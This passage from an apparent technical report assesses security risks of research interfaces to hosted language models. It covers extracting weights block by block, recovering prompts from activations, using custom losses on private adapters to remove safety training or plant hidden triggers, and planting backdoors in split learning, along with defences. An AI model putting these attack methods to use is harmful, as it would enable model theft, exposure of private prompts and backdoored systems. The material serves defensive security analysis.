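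Giving the attacker more information didn't solve the problem either. Biswas and colleagues did this, but their attack's copies of two networks trained on CIFAR-10 agreed with the originals on only 56% and 58% of test images. Most of the obstacles that Carlini and colleagues list would also remain even if researchers could replace activations. Language models are orders of magnitude larger than any network extracted so far. They contain attention and normalisation layers that the methods can't handle, and they use activation functions other than ReLU.

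The attacks failed when the hidden part of the model was deep, which suggests that researchers would struggle to copy a hosted model. This evidence would be nearly decisive if a researcher had to copy the whole model in one piece, but a researcher who can read activations at many depths can try to copy it one block at a time.

### Copying one block at a time

If the interface returns the activations after every block, the researcher knows what went into a block and what came out, and can train a copy of that block alone. The model's depth is then no longer the main obstacle to copying it.

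A transformer block usually has an attention layer, which lets each token's vector take in information from other tokens' vectors, usually earlier ones, and a feed-forward layer, which processes each vector separately. The feed-forward layer has one hidden layer, so it resembles the networks that Milli and colleagues' algorithm can recover. But their proof doesn't cover networks with more hidden units than inputs, and feed-forward layers usually have several times as many hidden units as inputs. Most language models also use smooth activation functions instead of ReLU, so their units don't have the sharp switching points that the algorithm looks for.

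The simplest form of attention is easier to recover, even though attention looks more complicated. An attention layer consists of several heads. Each head scores how relevant every vector in the sequence is to the current one, turns the scores into shares that add up to 1, and averages the vectors using those shares. Bhattamishra, Shah and colleagues (2026) proved in *Provably Learning Attention with Queries* that an attacker who can choose the input vectors can recover a single head exactly.

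The method relies on very short sequences. Suppose each vector is one number, and the head has a scoring weight *w* and an output weight *v*.

1. The attacker sends a sequence containing only the number 1. Its share must be 1, so the output is *v*. Say this is 4.
2. The attacker sends the sequence 2, 1. The scores are 2*w* and *w*, and the output is 4 plus 4 times the first number's share.
3. If the output is 7, the share is 0.75. The difference between the scores must then be the logarithm of 0.75 ÷ 0.25, so *w* is about 1.1.

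For vectors of width *d*, the method needs *d*² + *d* queries that each return a single number, the same as the number of unknown weights. It needs far fewer if the scoring weights have a simpler structure, as they do in most language models. It also tolerates small errors in the answers.

Real attention layers have many heads, and Bhattamishra and colleagues show that different sets of weights can then compute exactly the same function. But a thief could use any set that behaves identically to the developer's, and the proof uses an unusual case in which all the heads have the same scoring weights. The more important gap is that they have no method for recovering a layer with many heads. They leave that problem to future work.

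A researcher who can only read activations is in a weaker position, because the vectors entering each block are limited to those that text produces. Khilar (2026), in *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing*, built a toy model in which the inputs to a layer varied in only 8 of 64 directions. In one of the layer's tables of weights, 1,792 of the 2,048 degrees of freedom had no effect on any output, so no attacker could determine them from the model's behaviour. Someone who only wanted a copy that works on text would not need to recover them. Khilar sees the limited inputs as the reason nobody has extended Carlini and colleagues' attack to a second layer.

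Another difficulty is that a slightly wrong copy of one block passes slightly wrong activations to the next, and these errors could add up over a hundred blocks. Li and colleagues copied a single run of layers at the end of a network, so their results don't show how a chain of separately copied blocks would behave. A thief could probably reduce the errors by training the assembled copy on the original's outputs, but that requires enough computing power to train a model of that size.

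Reading activations at many depths weakens the argument that a model's depth makes it hard to copy, and replacing the activations weakens it a lot. But neither reduces the total number of weights the attacker has to recover.

### How much data exact recovery needs

To recover the weights of a hypothetical model with 10¹² weights exactly, an attacker has to solve for 10¹² unknown numbers. If the model's activations are 10,000 numbers wide, each returned vector provides at most 10,000 equations, so the attacker needs at least 10¹² ÷ 10,000 = 10⁸ vectors.

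These vectors contain 10¹² numbers in total, as many as the model has weights. At two bytes per number, each set takes up 2 terabytes. Stealing the weights through the interface means moving at least as much data out of the developer's machines as copying the weight file would.

The minimum depends on how precisely the developer stores the weights. Carlini and colleagues note that companies usually store large production models with 4 or 8 bits per weight. At 4 bits, the weights contain a quarter as much information, so 25 million two-byte vectors could be enough. Some rearrangements of the weights, such as reordering the hidden units, leave the model's behaviour unchanged, but this reduces the minimum only slightly.

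The attacker can send fewer tokens than the number of vectors needed, because one token can yield a vector from every block. Text alone carries much less information than these vectors. A choice among *K* options contains at most log₂ *K* bits, as Biswas and colleagues point out for predicted labels. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 therefore contains at most about 17 bits, while an activation vector of this size contains 160,000. The next table shows the minimum number of tokens for the hypothetical model, with two bytes per weight and 100 blocks.

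| What the attacker sees for each token | Bits per token | Minimum number of tokens |
|---|---|---|
| The token only | 17 | 10¹² |
| Activations from one block | 160,000 | 10⁸ |
| Activations from all 100 blocks | 16 million | 10⁶ |

With activations from every block, the minimum is a million tokens, or a thousand prompts of a thousand tokens each. Limiting the amount of data that leaves the developer's machines would therefore protect the model better than limiting the number of prompts, which would do little. A study that saves one layer's activations for 1,000 prompts of 100 tokens takes away 100,000 vectors, or 2 gigabytes, a thousandth of the minimum for the whole model. Some interpretability methods train a second network on hundreds of millions of vectors or more, but researchers could run those on the developer's machines and take away only the results.

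The estimate assumes that every returned number gives the attacker new information, and that the attacker has a method to solve the equations. Bhattamishra and colleagues' method for a single head meets this ideal, but most methods fall far short of it.

Recovering even the last layer of a language model can take far more outputs than counting numbers suggests. Finlayson and colleagues consider a model the size of OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo, with an estimated width of 4,650 and a vocabulary of 101,281 tokens. By the same count as before, about 4,650 complete sets of output scores would be enough to recover its last layer. The best method that uses outputs alone needs 10.8 million, at a cost of about $150,000, and still recovers the layer only up to an unknown rotation. For a model with 70 billion weights, they estimate a cost of over $16 million and thousands of years of computing.

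An attacker who also saw the activations entering the last layer could recover its weights without the unknown rotation. The layer is linear, so the attacker would only have to solve ordinary linear equations, using about 4,650 pairs of activations and output scores. This is the clearest case in which a research interface would make it easier to steal weights. The same method wouldn't work on the blocks before the last layer, because they aren't linear.

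Even at the theoretical minimum, recovering the weights exactly would require downloading 2 terabytes of activations and using an attack that nobody has demonstrated on a real transformer. An attacker who could take that much data unnoticed might find it easier to copy the weights file directly.

### Why the estimate doesn't apply to a functional copy

The minimum of 10⁸ vectors comes from having to determine every weight. A functional copy only has to behave like the original, and its maker can get most of the necessary information from other sources, such as public text or an open-weight model. The copy can also be smaller and have a different architecture. No similar calculation gives a minimum number of queries for a functional copy, and Train-ME needs no gradient queries.

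Biswas and colleagues' copies of their two smallest artificial networks agreed with the originals on 98.9% to 99.9% of new inputs, but the researchers stress that such agreement doesn't show that the copies have the same weights. For instance, doubling the weights going into a ReLU unit and halving those coming out changes none of the network's outputs.

Stealing a frontier model's weights gives the thief everything the model can do, including abilities that safety training has hidden, and the thief needs only enough hardware to run it. Making a functional copy requires paying to train a model, which learns only the behaviour that its maker thought to draw out. Training a good copy might take a large share of the computing power that a frontier developer has.

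In the RUSI report, Hurel and colleagues define model theft as acquiring a functional copy of a model, either by taking its weights or by distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. Their main example of distillation didn't involve research access. In 2025, OpenAI said that the Chinese company DeepSeek may have used large numbers of automated queries to distil OpenAI's models. Customers can attempt this through the ordinary interface, so a high risk of "model theft" in this sense doesn't necessarily come from access to activations or gradients.

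The quality of such copies is less certain. *From Models to Services* cites an early finding that imitation mostly captures a model's style and rarely its factual knowledge or abilities. This finding may not hold for newer copies trained on far more text, and OpenAI's complaint suggests that developers take distillation seriously.

A research interface would probably help someone make a functional copy of a hosted model, but how much it would help is unknown. In Milli and colleagues' tests, the advantage of gradients shrank as networks became more complex. Activations are most useful to someone whose own model has layers that correspond to the original's, whereas almost any language model can train on text. Raw chains of thought are text, and they show step by step how the model solves a problem, so they may be more useful for distillation than activations. Charnock and colleagues place raw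 chains of thought in their lowest access level and full activations in their highest. That order makes sense for protecting the weights, but less sense for preventing distillation.

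## Whether these attacks show risks to researchers' data and to the model's integrity

Most attacks on split learning target private data. Their main lesson, that someone with a prompt's activations can often recover the prompt, also applies to hosted language models. BiSR recovered a client's text in split fine-tuning, where the server had good approximations of the client's layers. Recent attacks work on activations from complete models, including their middle layers, which researchers often study because they are good places to detect what a model represents.

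### Recovering a prompt from its activations

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that two different prompts almost never give a language model the same activations, even if only the last token's activations are compared. The proof assumes smooth activation functions, random starting weights and ordinary gradient descent. The result might not hold if the weights are stored with fewer bits, but the researchers found no two prompts with the same activations in billions of tests on six models.

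This doesn't yet make the prompt easy to find. Their algorithm, SIPIT, finds it for an attacker who has the model's weights and the activations at every position of one layer. As in the PIDI attack, the attacker can recover the tokens from left to right, because later tokens don't affect earlier activations.

1. Try each token in the vocabulary as the first token until the activations match the stored ones.
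2. Keep that token and try each possible second token after it.
3. Continue to the end of the prompt.

With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, recovering a 50-token prompt one token at a time takes at most 5 million tries. Checking whole prompts would take up to 10²⁵⁰ tries. Nikolaou and colleagues have no efficient method for an attacker who has only the last token's activations.

Other attacks adjust a guess at the prompt until its activations match the observed ones. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (Słowikowski and Majewski, 2026) did this with the last layer of GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and concluded that its activations are as sensitive as the text itself. *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (Dong, Meng and colleagues, 2025) attacked larger models. Its method searches for the 4,096 coordinates of each token's embedding and then picks the token with the nearest embedding,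 rather than choosing directly among Llama-3's 128,000 tokens.

The next table gives their results for short prompts and a 32-layer Llama-2 model. The F1 score measures how well the recovered tokens match the original ones, with a maximum of 100. For layer 2, the researchers used a simpler method that adjusts the embeddings directly.

| Layer | F1 score | Prompts recovered exactly |
|---|---|---|
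| 2 | 88 | 53% |
| 8 | 83 | 48% |
| 16 | 69 | 32% |
| 24 | 75 | 27% |
| 32 | 56 | 4% |

An earlier attack that used only the model's output text scored 76 on the same prompts, so an attacker can learn a lot about a short prompt from ordinary answers. But that attack recovered only 16% of the prompts exactly, and it failed when Dong and colleagues tried it on a longer prompt. Their attack scored 87 on a medical question of 4,112 tokens, using the middle layer of an 8-billion-weight Llama-3 model. It also scored 88 on long mental health questions to a model with 70 billion weights, although that took seven times as long and ten times as much memory.

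### Recovering a prompt without the weights

Someone who studies a closed model through an interface doesn't have its weights but could still run SIPIT by sending each candidate token to the interface. This might take 100,000 requests for each token recovered, which the developer would probably notice.

Dong and colleagues tested two approaches that take fewer resources. The first relies on many models being fine-tuned versions of public ones. The attacker trains the public model until its activations resemble those of the hosted one, then attacks the copy. This worked poorly. On mental health questions, the best scores were 43 against a medical version of Llama-3 and 31 against Llama-3.1, compared with 98 for an attacker who had Llama-3's weights.

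In the second approach, the attacker sends their own text to the hosted model, records the activations, and trains a small language model to translate them back into text. With fewer than 9,500 training examples, this attack scored 91 on mental health questions sent to the 70-billion-weight model and 60 on programming tasks, which resembled the training text less. The translations sometimes left out whole sentences.

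This approach is more worrying for research access because the attacker only needs to send text and read activations, which research interfaces are meant to allow. A translator trained on one model can also work on a related one. One trained on Llama-3.1's activations scored 79 when Dong and colleagues applied it to Llama-3's.

They also tested several defences against the translator. Storing the model's weights with 8 or 4 bits made almost no difference. Adding noise to the embeddings cut the model's accuracy on a standard multiple-choice test to below 40% before it had much effect on the attack. Setting 70% or more of the activations to zero reduced the model's accuracy to chance, yet the recovered text still scored over 70 out of 100 for similarity in meaning. An attack that recovered no correct tokens scored 44 on the same scale, so the score of 70 overstates how much text was recovered.

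### Who would hold the activations

Unlike a split learning client, a researcher who uses a hosted model sends the text itself to the developer, so the developer gains nothing by reconstructing it from activations. The danger is that people who have the activations but not the text could reconstruct it.

Dong and colleagues give the example of an outside auditor who reads activations to check a model's safety and secretly stores them. A developer might let evaluators study activations from real customers' conversations but withhold the text to protect the customers. These attacks show that withholding the text would do very little to protect them.

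Researchers could also expose their own data. An evaluator who publishes activations from a secret set of test questions may be revealing the questions. A hospital that deletes its patients' notes but keeps the activations hasn't fully deleted the notes. Both should store and share activations under the same rules as the original text. Where possible, they should keep only results that contain much less information, such as a single probe score for each document.

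To recover the data from stored activations, an outsider still needs the model, a closely related model, or an already trained translator. This gives some protection to activations from a closed model, but none to those from an open-weight model.

### What a researcher controls by supplying the loss

In feature-space hijacking, the server controls what the client's layers learn. Tinker's custom loss functions reverse these roles, because the researcher supplies the training signal and the company's machines use it to train the model.

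The company sees the training text but can't tell from the gradient what the researcher is trying to achieve. For example, the researcher could submit polite refusals to dangerous requests with a loss that trains the model to be less likely to produce them, which the company couldn't detect by checking the text alone.

The damage depends on which weights the training can change. Suppose the model is a single frozen weight of 3, and each researcher has a private adapter that adds a number, initially 0, to that weight. One researcher chooses a loss that pushes their number to −6. Their version now multiplies its input by −3, while everyone else's still multiplies by 3. If the researcher had trained the shared weight instead, everyone's version would have changed.

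A researcher with a private adapter can therefore change their own version of the model a great deal, and might remove its safety training or give it a hidden trigger. They can't change the original model, other researchers' adapters or the version that customers use. Unlike the hijacking server, they also can't see anyone else's inputs, because only their own data passes through their adapter.

A modified version can still be dangerous when only its owner uses it, since it may answer questions that the original refuses. An adapter can also harm other people if its owner publishes it or the developer merges it into a shared model. The developer should then test the adapter's behaviour, because the training text and gradients may not reveal what it learned.

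Researchers depend on the developer's honesty. Shabbir and colleagues note that split learning has no robust way to verify the integrity of training. Khan and Michalas describe an attack in which the server inserts a trigger into its own layers after training ends. Researchers who study a hosted model likewise have no direct way to check that it is the same model customers use.

### How one client can reconstruct another's data

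A client in U-shaped split learning also supplies the training signal, because it calculates the loss. But all the clients train the same network, so each can influence the results of the others' training. In a known attack on federated learning, one participant reconstructs typical examples of another's data. Pasquini and colleagues showed that this attack also works in split learning, although some researchers had expected that splitting the network would prevent it.

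The malicious client wants to know what the examples in one class look like, for instance a class of photographs of one person. It has no such examples of its own, so it trains an image generator to produce them. It also controls a dummy class. The attack alternates between two kinds of round.

1. **Poisoning round:** the client labels its generated images as the dummy class and trains the network on them normally. The network learns to tell the fakes from the real class, while honest clients keep teaching it what the real class looks like.
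2. **Generator round:** the client labels new generated images as the target class. It uses the resulting gradient to improve only the generator, so that the network finds the next images more convincing.

In the second round, the server would learn to accept the fakes as real, because it updates its layers with every gradient it receives. To prevent this, the client multiplies its gradient by 0.00001 before sending it and multiplies the gradient it gets back by 100,000.

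The network with one weight on each side shows why this works. If the client calculates the loss itself, it normally sends the server a gradient of −4. The server changes its weight by 0.04 and returns −12. With the trick, the client sends −0.00004, so the server changes its weight by only 0.0000004 and returns −0.00012. The client multiplies this by 100,000 to recover −12.

Pasquini and colleagues ran the attack with ten honest clients and one malicious one for 10,000 rounds, on handwritten digits and photographs of faces. The generated images resembled the target class when inspected by eye. The attack produces typical examples of a class rather than copies of particular records, but that is still a serious breach when every image in the class shows the same person. A server could try to detect the attack by looking for unusually small gradients, but honest clients also send small gradients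 when the network already classifies their examples confidently.

### Backdoors that clients plant in the shared network

A backdoor makes a network give the attacker's chosen answer whenever the input contains a certain trigger, and behave normally otherwise. A client that holds the labels can plant one by adding the trigger to some of its training examples and changing their labels. Clients can also tamper directly with the activations they send, as *ProtoGuard-SL* (2026) describes. A client without the labels may first have to infer them, for instance by model completion, and then attach the trigger to examples of the class it wants the network to predict.

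*SafeSplit* (Rieger, Pegoraro and colleagues, 2025) proposes a defence against backdoors in U-shaped split learning where clients take turns training. A backdoor planted by one client passes to every client that trains afterwards. The server can't see the clients' data or layers, but it can examine how each client's turn changed the server's layers.

1. The server saves its layers after every turn and keeps as many recent versions as there are clients.
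2. It separates the broad patterns in each change from the fine detail, and measures how far the broad patterns are from those of other turns.
3. It measures how abruptly the direction of the weights changed.
4. It accepts a version only if both measurements are among the lowest for a majority of the versions. The next client starts from the latest accepted version, along with the matching client layers.

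The reasoning is that a backdoor contradicts what the network has already learned, so planting one requires unusually large changes. The table shows the results with ten clients, two of them malicious. Backdoor success is the share of inputs containing the trigger for which the model gave the attacker's answer.

| Data | Backdoor success, no defence | Backdoor success, SafeSplit | Normal accuracy, no defence | Normal accuracy, SafeSplit |
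|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, cars in front of stripes | 59.3% | 0.0% | 66.6% | 62.7% |
| CIFAR-10, pixel trigger | 100.0% | 0.3% | 66.6% | 66.4% |
| MNIST | 86.2% | 0.0% | 98.7% | 98.8% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 79.8% | 3.4% | 83.0% | 84.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 93.3% | 0.1% | 76.8% | 76.5% |
| Traffic signs | 30.0% | 0.6% | 58.0% | 63.7% |

SafeSplit also stopped attackers who trained their backdoors to look normal on its two measurements. When nobody attacked, accuracy on CIFAR-10 after 50 rounds was slightly lower with the defence (66.6%) than without it (69.3%).

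*SecureSplit* (Dou, Cui and colleagues, 2026) addresses the case where clients hold different data about the same examples, train at the same time and don't have the labels. The server compresses the activations to two dimensions, which keeps similar examples close together, and then expands them again in a way that exaggerates the remaining differences. It finds the median and draws a boundary around the half of the examples closest to it. It then widens the boundary by up to two thirds, or by less if the activations are widely scattered, and discards everything outside.

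With one malicious client in four and no defence, five kinds of backdoor attack succeeded on 43% to 94% of inputs with the trigger, depending on the attack and the dataset. SecureSplit reduced this to between 2% and 9%, usually with slightly better accuracy on normal inputs. One of the five attacks searched for the strongest trigger that would stay inside the boundary, and it still succeeded 14% of the time when three of eight clients were malicious.

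Dou and colleagues also adapted SecureSplit to the U-shaped version and compared it with SafeSplit. Backdoors succeeded 15% to 32% of the time against SafeSplit and 4% to 8% of the time against SecureSplit. But on MNIST, Dou and colleagues found a 23% success rate against SafeSplit, where Rieger and colleagues had found none, even though both tests had two malicious clients out of ten. Until someone explains this difference, the comparison is weak evidence that SecureSplit is the better defence.

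SafeSplit assumes that most clients are honest, and SecureSplit assumes that most of the training data is clean. *ZORRO* (2025) makes neither assumption. Its clients check their own updates for signs of a backdoor and use cryptographic proofs to show one another that they ran the check properly, without revealing their weights.

### When users share only frozen weights

Client-side reconstruction and client-planted backdoors both need weights that several users train. The malicious client learns about other clients' data because they keep training the shared network on their data. Its backdoor harms them because they use the weights that the malicious client changed. If researchers share only a frozen model, one researcher's text never enters the weights that another uses, and replacing activations through nnsight affects only a single run.

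Part of the reconstruction attack would still work on a frozen model. The attacker shrank the gradients to keep the server's layers almost unchanged, which freezing already does, so an attacker could train a generator without that step. But the generator could reveal only the developer's training data, not what other researchers had sent to the model. This would matter most if the training data were private.

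One of Rieger and colleagues' experiments comes close to testing private changes to a shared model. The malicious clients trained their backdoor only into the last layers, which clients hold, and sent the server only gradients from clean examples. The backdoor never worked, even without a defence. This suggests that an attacker who can't influence the large shared part of a network has trouble harming other users.

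The experiment doesn't rule out a backdoor in a private adapter. In the main CIFAR-10 network, the clients' last layers had only about 5,000 of the network's 11 million weights, and honest clients kept retraining them. An adapter can change many layers, and nobody but its owner retrains it. The owner could probably give it a backdoor, but this would affect only people who use that adapter.

Frozen weights also don't protect users from faults in the computers they share. To save time, a hosted model stores intermediate results for the tokens it has already processed, and Nikolaou and colleagues name a leak of these results as one way for an attacker to obtain activations. Dong and colleagues mention another attack, in which the attacker learns about users' prompts from differences in response time. Preventing such leaks requires keeping users' sessions separate, which the defences against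 backdoors don't do.
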